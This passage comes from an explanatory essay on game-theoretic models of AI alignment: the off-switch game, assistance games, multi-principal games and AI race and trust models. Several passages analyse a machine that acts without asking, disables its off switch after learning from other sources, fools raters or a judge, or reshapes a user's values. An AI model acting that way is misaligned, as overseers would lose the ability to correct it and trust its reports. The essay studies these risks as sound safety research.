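Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate what the person and the machine can achieve if they coordinate perfectly before the person learns θ. They say that programming both players to follow a set policy is "clearly infeasible in reality" and leave the coordination problem to later work. To teach well, the person also has to know what the machine will infer. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that either player can compute what the machine will believe under any given policy for the person, because both know the prior. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also assumes that the prior is common knowledge, but describes this as unlikely in real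 applications.

Alternatively, the players can work out a code as they go. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), a person and an assistant without a common language interact repeatedly and learn to communicate by observing each other's actions. The paper's algorithms bring the pair's total reward close to a fixed fraction of what the best joint policy would have earned. This only partly solves the coordination problem, because early misunderstandings are much more harmful in some tasks than in others.

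### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models whether a machine in an assistance game would let a person switch it off. The machine can act at once without consulting the person, propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it or switch the machine off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the action is worth +1 to the person with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the machine defers and she never errs, she allows the action only when it is good, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6. If she errs with probability ε, that value becomes 0.6(1 − ε) − 0.4ε = 0.6 − ε. The machine therefore defers only if ε is below 0.4.

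The same calculation gives the limit for other beliefs:

| Probability that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring | Machine defers if ε is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 − ε | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 − ε | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 − ε | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 − ε | no value (it acts if she ever errs) |

In each row the limit equals the machine's own chance of being wrong, so it defers to anyone who errs less often than it would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that the machine never loses by deferring to a rational person, and strictly gains if it is unsure whether the action is good or bad. A machine that is certain of a person's preferences has no reason to defer to her if she is fallible. This can be the right result, as in their example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't give the child an off switch.

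Making a machine doubt itself for the sake of safety also makes it less useful. Suppose a good action is worth 1, a bad one −1, and doing nothing 0. The action is good 95% of the time, but the machine puts the chance at 60%, and the person misjudges the action 10% of the time. The machine defers to the person and earns 0.85 on average, whereas acting would have earned 0.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this loss grows when the machine has more actions to choose from.

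The machine's doubt may also be temporary. If its belief rises from 60% to 95% as it learns, the person's permitted error rate falls from 40% to 5%. In the model, the machine can learn what she wants only from her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn more from those sources and then decide for itself.

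In this model too, asking doesn't reduce the payoff. If each request takes away 0.1 of the payoff, the limit in the first row falls from 0.4 to 0.3. If each request takes away 0.4, the machine won't defer even to someone who never errs.

### A correct model of human error

So far the machine has known ε. If ε is really 0.05 but the machine believes it is 0.45, it underestimates a competent person and acts at once, earning 0.2 when deferring would have earned 0.55.

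The original analysis assumes that people err less often as the stakes rise. Under its formula, a person who errs 40% of the time when an action is worth +1 or −1 errs less than 2% of the time when it is worth +10 or −10. This seems reasonable for everyday choices, but much less so for the decisions where an off switch matters most, which may be unfamiliar and hard to understand. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) removes this assumption by treating the person as rational but with a utility function that varies at random. The machine's best action can then be calculated for any pattern of errors, but the machine still has to know the pattern.

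A machine might learn the pattern of human behaviour from data. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models of how people act in a version of the video game Minecraft where players build a house from a plan. The two models that assumed people act almost optimally predicted real players' actions poorly and finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, compared with 25% for real players. Models that combined planning with imitation of recorded players predicted actions much better and finished about 26%. The recordings covered only 18 sessions with five people.

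This is encouraging, but the researchers had given the players the plan, so they knew that a block in the wrong place was a mistake. Outside such experiments, nobody has the person's plan, and a machine has to infer both her preferences and her errors from the same behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring is consistent with the noisily rational pursuit of some goal. If a woman keeps losing at chess, a machine that assumes she plays well can always find a goal that fits, such as wanting to lose.

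### A prior that includes the true preferences

Bayesian learning can't raise a probability from zero. If the machine's prior assigns zero probability to an action being harmful and the person reached for the switch, the machine would take that as one of her rare mistakes. If she errs 1% of the time, it calculates an expected value of 1 for acting and 0.99 for deferring, so it acts. If the true odds are still 60 to 40, acting is worth 0.2 and deferring would have been worth 0.59.

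Giving the machine a very broad prior would deal with preferences its designers failed to think of, though the machine would learn more slowly. A broad prior wouldn't fix a fault in how the machine uses it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies machines that have the correct prior over the person's preferences but a 10% chance of a sign error in their reward function, which they don't account for. In one of these games, the person's expected payoff is negative whatever she does.

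A designer could include such bugs in the prior, but only the kinds she can describe in advance. This seems a good reason to build some off switches outside the machine's reasoning, so that they work whether or not it calculates that deferring is worthwhile.

### People who misjudge what they want

The person in an assistance game knows her own preferences, θ, from the start, though she may be bad at acting on them. Real people try things and find that they were mistaken about what they wanted, and some experiences distort their judgement. For example, a person using an addictive app may sincerely ask for more of it.

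*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) examines when a machine can learn the true reward even though some of the rewards it observes are wrong. This depends on whether it can check one observation against another. The paper concludes that, in most realistic settings, a machine in an assistance game can't learn the true reward if the senses that supply the evidence are corrupt. If the only evidence about the app comes from people while they are using it, the machine has no other evidence to check theirs against. Learning from stories works better, because people can describe and judge situations they aren't in.

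That result depends on a reading of what a machine observes in an assistance game, which the paper inferred only heuristically from the original definition. A person could, for example, set limits on the app the evening before, and the machine could treat those as evidence too. It would then need a rule for weighing her choices at one time against her choices at another, and the assistance game doesn't supply one. (Whether any parameter could capture everything a person values is a separate question.)

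### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and keep the person perfectly rational. In their main example, a machine has some code for deleting the person's files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the machine knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

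| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the machine always waits for permission, the person can't tell which code it has. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff from running the code is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is 2. Their expected payoff is then 1. They do better if the machine runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. She can then infer from the wait that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and avoids the crash. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75. Under this pair of policies, which is the best possible, the machine bypasses the person half the time.

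Giving the person more information doesn't always make the machine defer more. In a variant with three versions (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0), the machine always waits if she can see only the first digit. If she can see the whole number, the best policy is for the machine to run one type of code without asking. Letting the machine communicate more can also make it defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the machine one more possible message changes its best behaviour from always waiting to almost never waiting. But if the machine can tell her everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss, because she then has all the information when she decides.

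If the payoffs are correct, nothing has gone wrong here, and the person should be glad that the machine didn't wait, because she gets 1.75 instead of 1. But Garber and colleagues argue that a payoff function may leave out some of what a person cares about, in which case she has lost a chance to object. A rule that the machine must always wait would lower her payoff by 0.75 in this game, and she might reasonably accept that loss to protect herself against a mistake in the payoffs.

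The policy also relies on her understanding what it means when the machine waits. Garber and colleagues consider a person who ignores what the waiting means, like players of the number-guessing game who reason only one step ahead. Giving such a person more information can lower the payoff, so the machine may have a reason to keep her less informed even though they share the same goal. It isn't known how common such cases are outside constructed examples.

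### Assistance games in practice

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only for toy problems with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for their Minecraft game, where the goal is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. A standard training method produced an assistant that did almost nothing, because most of its early attempts to place blocks were wrong and it learned to stop trying. They had more success when they trained one network to predict both the goal and the person's next action, then used these predictions to plan.

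The resulting assistant built about 26% of the house when working with a simulated player and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3%. Real players rated the first assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, and a human expert 4.0. When a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, the first assistant removed the others like them, so it had learned to treat a correction as evidence about the plan.

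Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. Assistants usually learn from people's ratings of their answers, which can reward them for fooling the raters. In the proposed game, fooling the user wouldn't help because the judge would know the task, but the assistant would still have a reason to fool the judge if it could.

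Later work applies related ideas to the narrower problem of when to ask a question. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains an assistant in conversations with a simulated user. The assistant's reward depends partly on the number of questions it asks and the length of its final answer, so it has to learn when a question is worth asking. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the hidden parameter is a description in ordinary language of what the user wants. The assistant can ask about it, but the effort reduces both players' reward. This follows the same logic as the off-switch game, except that the user can give more than a yes-or-no answer.

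The second of these papers also addresses human error. It deliberately gives the assistant a model of the user that differs from the simulated user it is tested with. This is a fairer test than giving the assistant an exact model, but the model and the simulated user may resemble each other more than either resembles a person.

### Several people

A machine that serves several people can't share a single payoff with all of them unless they want the same things. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a machine that tries to maximise the sum of the payoffs of the people it serves. They point out that impossibility theorems about voting apply to this machine, so those people may have reason to mislead it.

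For instance, a machine might have to choose between building a park and a library. Ana values the park at 3 and the library at 2, while Ben values the park at 0 and the library at 2. The library has the higher total, 4 to 3. If Ana claims that the park is worth 10 to her, the machine builds the park, so she gains 1 and Ben loses 2. In a game with one person, she would never gain by lying to the machine, because she would be worse off if it made a mistake.

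Fickinger and colleagues explore one way to limit attempts to mislead the machine. People first show their preferences by choosing among the options themselves, and they receive what they choose. Anyone who wants to mislead the machine must then use some of their own turns on options they like less. This should discourage small lies, but less so if the machine goes on to make many more decisions than people made while it watched, just as giving up 0.02 was a small loss compared with influencing 90 staples.

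### Several developers

Two AI systems from different developers can fail to cooperate even if each serves its own developer perfectly. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) traces one such failure to welfare functions, which are rules for ranking outcomes that affect several parties.

Suppose the systems can agree on a deal worth 6 to A and 2 to B, or one worth 4 to A and 3 to B. Without an agreement, each gets 0. A's system has learned to prefer the highest total, so it insists on the first deal. B's has learned to prefer the deal that gives the worse-off party the most, so it insists on the second. Each follows a defensible idea of fairness, but both developers end up with nothing. The paper proposes "norm-adaptive" policies, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. These could make agreement possible if one system adapts. If both adapt at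 once, they may swap positions and still disagree, and when a system is known to be flexible, others have a reason to hold out for the deal they prefer.

Agreeing on a welfare function beforehand helps, but it may not be enough. In a repeated game of chicken, two systems might both accept that taking turns to swerve is fair. They will still crash if each expects the other to swerve first. Their developers would also have to agree on who swerves first, and they can't foresee every situation that will require such an agreement.

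The systems also need compatible beliefs. Clifton describes two countries that dispute a territory and could let a computer simulation of the war decide who gets it. Suppose the territory is worth 10, a war would inflict losses worth 2 on each side, and a simulator that both trust gives the first country a 60% chance of winning. Fighting is worth 4 to the first country and 2 to the second, while accepting the simulated result is worth 6 and 4. But if each country trusts only its own system's forecast, and each forecast gives its own side a 90% chance, both expect 7 from fighting and neither accepts the simulation.

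## What payoffs leave out about human values

The payoffs in all these models include assumptions about what people value. Some results about AI races depend more on those assumptions than on what the players know about each other.

### Where the numbers come from

A payoff is a number that represents a player's preferences, not an amount of money or happiness. In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive payoffs from a player's preferences between gambles. The earlier pause-or-race table assigned 0 to a disaster, 3 to a joint pause and 5 to a safe win after racing alone. If we set the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 5, the 3 means that the developer is indifferent between a joint pause and a gamble with a 60% chance of the win and a 40% chance of disaster.

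This is why the game in that table stopped being a prisoner's dilemma at a 40% risk of disaster. Giving the pause a payoff of 3 assumes that the developer would accept any risk below 40% for the chance to win alone. If it would accept only risks below 10%, the pause would be worth 4.5 and the game would stop being a prisoner's dilemma at a 10% risk.

The method works only for preferences that meet four conditions, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out before criticising them:

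- Completeness: the player can rank any two outcomes or gambles, with ties allowed.
- Transitivity: a player that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- Continuity: preferences change gradually as probabilities change.
- Independence: adding the same chance of a third outcome to both options doesn't change which one the player prefers.

Some people think that no prize from AI could justify even a tiny chance of human extinction. The continuity axiom rules out this view, because no finite payoff for extinction can represent it.

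### Options that a person can't rank

Completeness is the most disputed condition. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, adding £100 to one would make her prefer it, and it probably wouldn't. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap and cite experiments that found such gaps. A head of government might have one between a rival's safe victory and a victory of their own that ended democracy at home. A model can't calculate a best reply for a player who can't compare the outcomes.

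The usual defence of completeness is that gaps in your preferences let others exploit you. Suppose Maya can't rank a job in Lisbon against a job in Oslo, though she prefers the Lisbon job with a £100 bonus to the same job without it. She has the Lisbon offer with the bonus and swaps it for Oslo, since she doesn't prefer it to Oslo. She then swaps Oslo for Lisbon without the bonus. She has lost £100 through trades that each seemed acceptable.

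The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that Maya can protect herself by refusing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Under this rule, she would reject the second swap. This answers the charge of irrationality, but her choice now depends on her past offers, so we can't predict it by assigning a fixed number to the Lisbon job.

A government that has to race or pause will trade its values off against each other whether or not it can rank them, but a decision made under pressure may not show how it would decide next time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single scale for tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people willingly trade cost against quality or time against comfort. Few people would treat political freedom and the survival of humanity that way.

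Gaps in how an AI assistant ranks outcomes might even make it safer. Suppose an assistant scores 0.9 for each request for help with writing and 0.6 for each request for tax advice. If it maximises its total score, it has a reason to steer its user towards writing. An assistant that ranked outcomes within each kind of task, but not across kinds, would have no such reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose this design, but say it is still unclear how to build it at scale.

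### Values that change during play

In most of the models, players' values stay the same, although people's values change as they learn and as they adapt to what is available. People also sometimes change their values deliberately, for example by practising an art to appreciate it better. A race could also change values. A government that spends years warning its citizens about a rival's victory may come to fear that victory more than it did at first.

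Some changes in what people want are easy to model. If a person discovers what she wanted all along, an AI can aim for what she would want if she were better informed. That doesn't help when her values change. Suppose an assistant can get a payoff of 5 by satisfying a woman's taste for long novels, or 8 by turning her into someone who loves short videos and satisfying that taste. If it counts her later satisfaction, it gains 3 by changing her. If it counts only her present tastes, it may hold her back from changes she would choose for herself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that a solution would have to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones, and that it isn't obvious how.

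### What a stated objective leaves out

Even someone with complete and stable preferences can't write them all down. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the objective a designer gives a machine with a contract. A complete contract would specify what each side owes in every circumstance. Real contracts are incomplete because the parties can't foresee everything, drafting is expensive, and a court couldn't verify some of the facts. For example, an agreement to deliver peas on Tuesday for $200 doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

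In an example from AI safety research, a robot earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. After its training, somebody puts a vase of water in its path. The reward doesn't account for vases, so the robot knocks this one over. A human worker whose contract pays only for moving boxes would walk around it. She expects that breaking the vase might mean paying for it, losing her job or feeling ashamed, so she treats her contract as if it contained an unwritten term about breakages.

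Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the parties to a contract have common knowledge that laws and customs will fill its gaps, which makes them more willing to sign an incomplete agreement. A worker can also rely on those customs to excuse her from unreasonable demands, such as finishing the job after her employer has locked her out.

Adding a penalty for broken vases would fix only this case. If the boxes held equipment that trauma patients urgently needed, nobody would care about the vase, unless it was sacred and the patients believed that breaking it would anger the gods. Adding other measurable goals can also backfire. Economists have shown that paying teachers by their pupils' test results can draw effort away from creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may work better.

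Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines that can predict whether a community would judge an action wrong and, if so, count that against the action. An assistance game, in which a machine learns a person's preferences by watching her, could do the same job only if she cared about the norm. If she would happily let the machine break her neighbour's vase to save ten minutes, a machine that satisfied her preferences would break it, even though doing so violates the community's norms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that people often prefer an action because of how they expect others to react, so norms can explain preferences, just as preferences can explain norms.

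A machine that learned a community's norms would learn its unjust ones too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their roles, such as assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. Agreement on such standards seems more achievable than agreement on values in general. Patients of different religions can agree that a doctor should keep their records private. But people have had centuries to work out what a doctor owes a patient, and have hardly begun to do so for a general-purpose AI assistant.

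### People who bear the risk but have no move

Most of the people an AI disaster would harm aren't players in the race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to advance their AI. If the leading system gets ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster may occur, which affects the firms only by permanently ending their profits. Neither this model nor the one by Han and colleagues gives people outside the race a payoff.

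How much difference would it make if developers counted harm to the public? In the pause-or-race table, let the risk per racer be 0.3, and charge each developer a cost k whenever a disaster happens, whoever caused it. The chance of a disaster is 30% with one racer and 51% with two. Racing alone is then worth 3.5 − 0.3k, pausing alone 0.7 − 0.3k, and a joint race 0.98 − 0.51k to each developer. These are A's payoffs for four values of k:

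| Public cost (k) | Both pause | A races alone | Both race | A pauses alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.50 | 0.98 | 0.70 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 | 3 | 3.20 | 0.47 | 0.40 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.5 | 3 | 3.05 | 0.22 | 0.25 | Chicken |
| 2 | 3 | 2.90 | −0.04 | 0.10 | Pausing is always better |

A does better by pausing if k is above 1.33 when B races, or above 1.67 when B pauses. So even if the technology and the developers' beliefs stay the same, raising k changes the game from a prisoner's dilemma below 1.33 to chicken between 1.33 and 1.67. Above 1.67, each developer pauses whatever the other does.

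These are small costs compared with what is at stake. Suppose that a disaster would cost everyone else 5,000 on the scale on which a safe solo win is worth 5. A developer would then pause if it gave the public's losses just over one three-thousandth of the weight it gives its own. (The comparison assumes that we can measure different people's gains and losses on one scale, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's method doesn't provide.)

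Fudenberg and Koh have a good reason to leave the public out of firms' payoffs. They ask when self-interested firms would slow down without government intervention, and they point out that firms which counted social losses would find it easier to do so. Omitting the public therefore strengthens a result that selfish firms can slow down, but it weakens a result that firms must race, because that result may hold only when k is close to 0.

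When the players are states, their governments only partly represent the public. Most people live outside the United States and China, and future generations have no vote anywhere. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a ruling party also wants to keep power, which can favour short-term choices over a country's long-term interests. They cite polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. In their model, this opinion matters only if it changes the payoff a government assigns to losing control.

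If the public were also a player, it could change the race even if developers stayed just as selfish. With k at 0 and the risk still at 0.3, a penalty of more than 0.5 on any developer that races would make pausing the best choice for both developers. Voters, courts and insurers might all be able to impose such a penalty, but a model whose only players are developers leaves them out.

### Whether a payoff can represent any motive

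Modellers can reply that payoffs don't have to be selfish. A developer that cares about the public has a high k, and one that cares about its rival can count part of the rival's payoff as its own. On this view, the objection applies to particular payoff numbers, not to the use of payoffs.

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, attacked this defence. If an observer defines a person's utility by what she chooses, she maximises it as long as her choices are consistent, whether she is "a single-minded egoist or a raving altruist". Sen called this approach "definitional egoism". Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, explain that his argument depends on distinguishing three motives, namely narrow self-interest, sympathy and commitment.

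Sympathy means that other people's welfare affects your own. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, you feel sympathy. Sen thought that acting on it was in one sense egoistic, because you relieve your own distress. Someone who acts against torture because it is wrong, whatever she would prefer to do, acts from commitment. She may feel better afterwards, but *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* (Peacock, 2019) argues that her action counts as commitment because of her reason for it, not its effect on her welfare.

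A payoff penalty such as k represents sympathy well, but commitment works differently. Suppose one developer has a k of 2, and another believes it has no right to gamble with strangers' lives. Both pause when the risk is 0.3. If the risk falls to 0.1, racing alone is worth 4.3 to the first developer, so it races if its rival is pausing, while the second still pauses. An observer who had seen only their choices at a risk of 0.3 couldn't have told them apart.

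A k above 15 would explain both of the second developer's choices. If it still paused at a risk of 0.01, k would have to be above 195. If it refused to accept any risk, no finite k would be high enough. A modeller can always find a k that fits the choices made so far, but only after seeing the choices that k was supposed to predict.

Sen complained that this leaves "a remarkably mute theory", which explains behaviour by preferences and then defines preferences by behaviour. He granted the economist Paul Samuelson's point that the theory isn't meaningless, since a person who chose inconsistently would refute it. But in practice, inconsistency is hard to distinguish from a change of taste. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, and a modeller could explain the old promise by a high k and the new one by a lower k. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly note that even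 a machine that does nothing can count as maximising some utility function.

Modellers can make real predictions if they set the payoffs before they see the choices, using separate evidence such as how much profit a company has given up for safety. But that evidence would have to be very precise. In the table, raising k from 1.3 to 1.7 switches a developer from always racing to always pausing, and nobody can measure a company's concern for the public that precisely.

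## What the models mean by trust and what they leave out

Trust has a narrower meaning in race models than in everyday use. People sometimes keep a promise because they gave their word, even when they would gain by breaking it. That motive is part of what most people mean by trust, but payoffs are a poor way to describe it.

### Three senses of trust

In most race models, trust is a probability. In the first assurance game described earlier, developer A trusts developer B enough to pause if A thinks B is more than 50% likely to pause. It doesn't matter whether A expects this because B is kind, afraid of regulators or short of chips.

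The models also rely on each player believing that the other is rational. This kind of trust can be a reason not to pause. If A is sure that B is rational and that B's payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, A is sure that B will race. Wheeler (2008), a paper on trust in world politics, discusses a different definition by the political scientist Andrew Kydd: trusting a rival means believing that it would rather return your cooperation than exploit it. This is a belief about the rival's preferences, which amounts to a belief about which game it is playing.

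In ordinary life, people also rely on someone's goodwill or their word. The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguishes this from relying on a person's habits or fears. Immanuel Kant took his walk so punctually that his neighbours could set their clocks by him. If he had overslept, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because he didn't walk for their sake. Baier also writes that "we can still rely where we no longer trust." For example, after a poisoning scare, shoppers may no longer trust the people around them but still count on security guards to frighten off poisoners.

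Suppose A pauses because B has lost its power supply, but B gets the power back early and races. A has made a bad forecast. If A had instead paused because B promised to pause too, B would have betrayed A by racing. A's payoff is the same in both cases, but A might react very differently to the betrayal, for example by refusing any later deal with B.

Baier adds that trusting someone usually means putting a particular thing in their care, with some freedom to decide how to look after it. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple has exceeded that freedom, however good her intentions. In assistance games, a machine that shares a person's payoff may act without asking whenever that raises the expected payoff. The person could reasonably feel that the machine had overstepped too, even if they liked the result.

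The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most philosophical accounts of trust concern trust between individuals. It isn't obvious that a company or a state can have goodwill. Its leaders can, but their successors may not feel bound by their promises.

### Why a promise may not bind

The philosopher Martin Hollis opened his book *Trust within Reason* with a chapter called *The paradox of trust* (1998), where he remarks that trust "works in practice but not in theory". His main example is a walk that Adam and Eve take along a trail with six inns. They have to agree to go on at each inn, and these are their payoffs for ending the walk there:

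| Inn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adam** | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| **Eve** | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

This is a centipede game, so the backward argument applies. Adam would stop at the fifth inn, so Eve would stop at the fourth, and so on back to the first, where Adam stops. Both would have done better if the game had ended at any inn from the third onwards.

Suppose Adam promises at the start to walk to the end. At the fifth inn, he gets 5 by breaking his promise and 4 by keeping it. If he looks only at consequences, he breaks it, and Eve, who knows this, stops at the fourth inn as before. According to Wheeler, Hollis concluded that promises lose their force when people treat them only as means to an end. Making Adam kinder doesn't solve the problem either, because the payoffs already include any pleasure he takes in pleasing Eve.

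If Eve thought that Adam felt bound by his promise, she might not stop at the fourth inn. Stopping gives her 4, while going on gives her 5 if he keeps his promise and 3 if he breaks it, so she should go on if she is more than 50% sure that he will keep it. Her trust still enters the calculation as a probability, but it is based on Adam's sense of obligation, which his payoffs leave out. Pelligra, in *Trusting in reason. Martin Hollis and the roots of plural rationality*, describes this as the difference between predicting what someone will do and expecting them to do what they ought to.

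The political scientist Keith Dowding, in *Rational choice and trust*, replies that rational choice theory can handle trust "trivially", by including it in the utility function. If guilt over breaking a promise lowers Adam's payoff by 2, stopping at the fifth inn is worth only 3 to him, and he walks on. This works for the example, but like the payoff penalties discussed earlier, it treats a commitment as a penalty that a big enough gain would outweigh. Real promises probably differ in this respect. Some people would break almost any promise for a large enough prize, and the prize in an AI race may be the largest anyone has been offered.

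### Repeated play and reputation

The usual reply to Hollis is that people meet again. The political scientist Russell Hardin called trust "encapsulated interest". On his account, I trust you because you want our relationship to continue, which gives you a selfish reason to look after my interests. The philosopher Lawrence Becker objected that this is only knowledge and power, not trust. *Trust, Distrust, and Power* responds that he oversimplifies considerably. Whether or not it counts as trust, this mechanism can support cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma.

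Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for a joint pause, 2 for a joint race and 0 for pausing alone. If two developers play this game once a year, always with a 90% chance of another year, it lasts ten years on average. If each will also race permanently once the other has raced, a developer that keeps to the pause expects 3 a year, or 30 in total. One that breaks it expects 4 in the first year and 2 a year for nine more years, or 22 in total. Both can therefore keep pausing without any goodwill.

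Now suppose that a developer that breaks the pause may win the race outright in the year it does so. It then receives a total of V, and the game ends before its rival can punish it. If we ignore later chances of winning, breaking the pause pays when V is above these values:

| Chance of winning outright | Breaking the pause pays if V is above |
|---|---|
| 10% | 102 |
| 25% | 54 |
| 50% | 38 |
| 100% | 30 |

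If winning is worth 60, the same as twenty years of joint pause, the fear of retaliation is enough to sustain the pause when the chance of winning is 10%, but not when it is 25%. Reputation therefore works best when the finish is far off and fails as it gets close, when a broken promise would matter most. If everyone knew which year would be the last, backward induction would undo the pause from the start. Faulkner (2017) notes in *The Problem of Trust* that this is true of any exchange with a known end.

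This result depends on the winner no longer needing anyone. If a lead in AI doesn't bring domination, the winner will still have to deal with its rivals, and V will be smaller. A company also has a reputation with employees, customers and regulators, who could punish it even if its defeated rival couldn't.

A person may care what others think of them even when they will never meet again. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that trusting someone shows you think well of them, and that most people want to deserve a good opinion, especially in front of witnesses. A public pledge has many witnesses. But as Faulkner points out, this desire has to outweigh the person's other motives, and someone who knows nothing about those motives can't tell whether it will.

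### Asking what "we" should do

Everyone on Hollis's trail asks, "What should I do, given what the other will do?" In his final chapter, *Trust in the light of reason*, progress along the trail depends on teamwork. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed a theory of how members of a team think, called team reasoning. A team reasoner asks, "What should we do?", finds the combination of choices that is best for the group, and does its part.

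Standard theory can't determine which of the assurance game's two equilibria the players will reach. Two team reasoners would compare the possible combinations of actions, see that a joint pause is best for both, and pause. They would also cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, although standard theory rules out cooperation there.

However, a developer can't be sure that its rival reasons in this way. Bacharach allowed for this by letting each player be a team reasoner only with some probability. Take the riskier assurance game from earlier, where a developer that pauses alone gets −3 and its rival gets 2. The average payoff per developer is 3 for a joint pause, 1 for a joint race and −0.5 if only one pauses. If each is a team reasoner with probability t and otherwise races, a plan for team reasoners to pause yields an average of

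3t² − 0.5 × 2t(1 − t) + (1 − t)² = 1 − 3t + 5t².

When t is above 60%, this beats the 1 that they would get if everyone raced. A developer that counted only its own payoff would have to be 80% sure of its rival before pausing. Team reasoning requires less confidence because it also counts the rival's gain, but it still requires some. Sugden also holds that people have reason to do their part only if they have some assurance that the others will do theirs.

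Experiments give team reasoning mixed support. In 2010, Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden ran two experiments comparing it with a rival theory of how people find focal points in one-off coordination games. According to the rival theory, players guess what others would pick if they didn't think much, and respond to that guess. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported the rival theory. They concluded that how people reason depends on the context.

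Less direct evidence comes from the trust game. In Faulkner's version, an investor with £100 can send any part of it to a stranger. The amount sent quadruples, and the stranger can return some or keep it all. A selfish stranger would keep everything, so a selfish investor would send nothing. In experiments, most people cooperate to some extent, even when they play once and know nothing about each other. They may be reasoning as a team, but kindness or a sense of fairness could produce the same behaviour.

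The American and Chinese governments seem unlikely to think of themselves as one team. Researchers at competing companies might find it easier, since many of them have trained together, changed employers and signed the same letters.

### Whether verification replaces trust

If trusting someone means doing without precautions, as Faulkner suggests, verification replaces trust. Developers who inspect each other are like Baier's shoppers, who rely on the guards. But good verification increases trust if trust means only a high probability of cooperation. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, an essay on strategy between states, recommends that rivals agree on technical tests to verify the limits on a system without revealing how it works. These tests would give them "confidence without naïve trust".

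Arms control shows that rivals can cooperate in this way. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their land-based intermediate-range missiles and to let each other's inspectors watch. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, and that year they signed a larger treaty on long-range weapons, also with inspections. The success of the first treaty may have made the second easier, though relations were improving for other reasons too. Inspections under the first treaty ended in 2001, after thirteen years, and had not produced trust that could last without them. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019.

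Checking on people can also make them less cooperative. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld had one participant decide how much money to give up for another's benefit, after the other had the chance to set a minimum. Most participants gave less when the other set one, and most of those who reacted badly said they took it as a sign of distrust. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated the experiment and found the same effect, but it was usually too small to make control counterproductive.

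This danger seems small for AI developers. Rivals who already suspect each other have little goodwill to lose, and inspecting every developer doesn't single any of them out. The danger may be greater inside a company, where staff often know about problems before any inspector does and can choose whether to report them.

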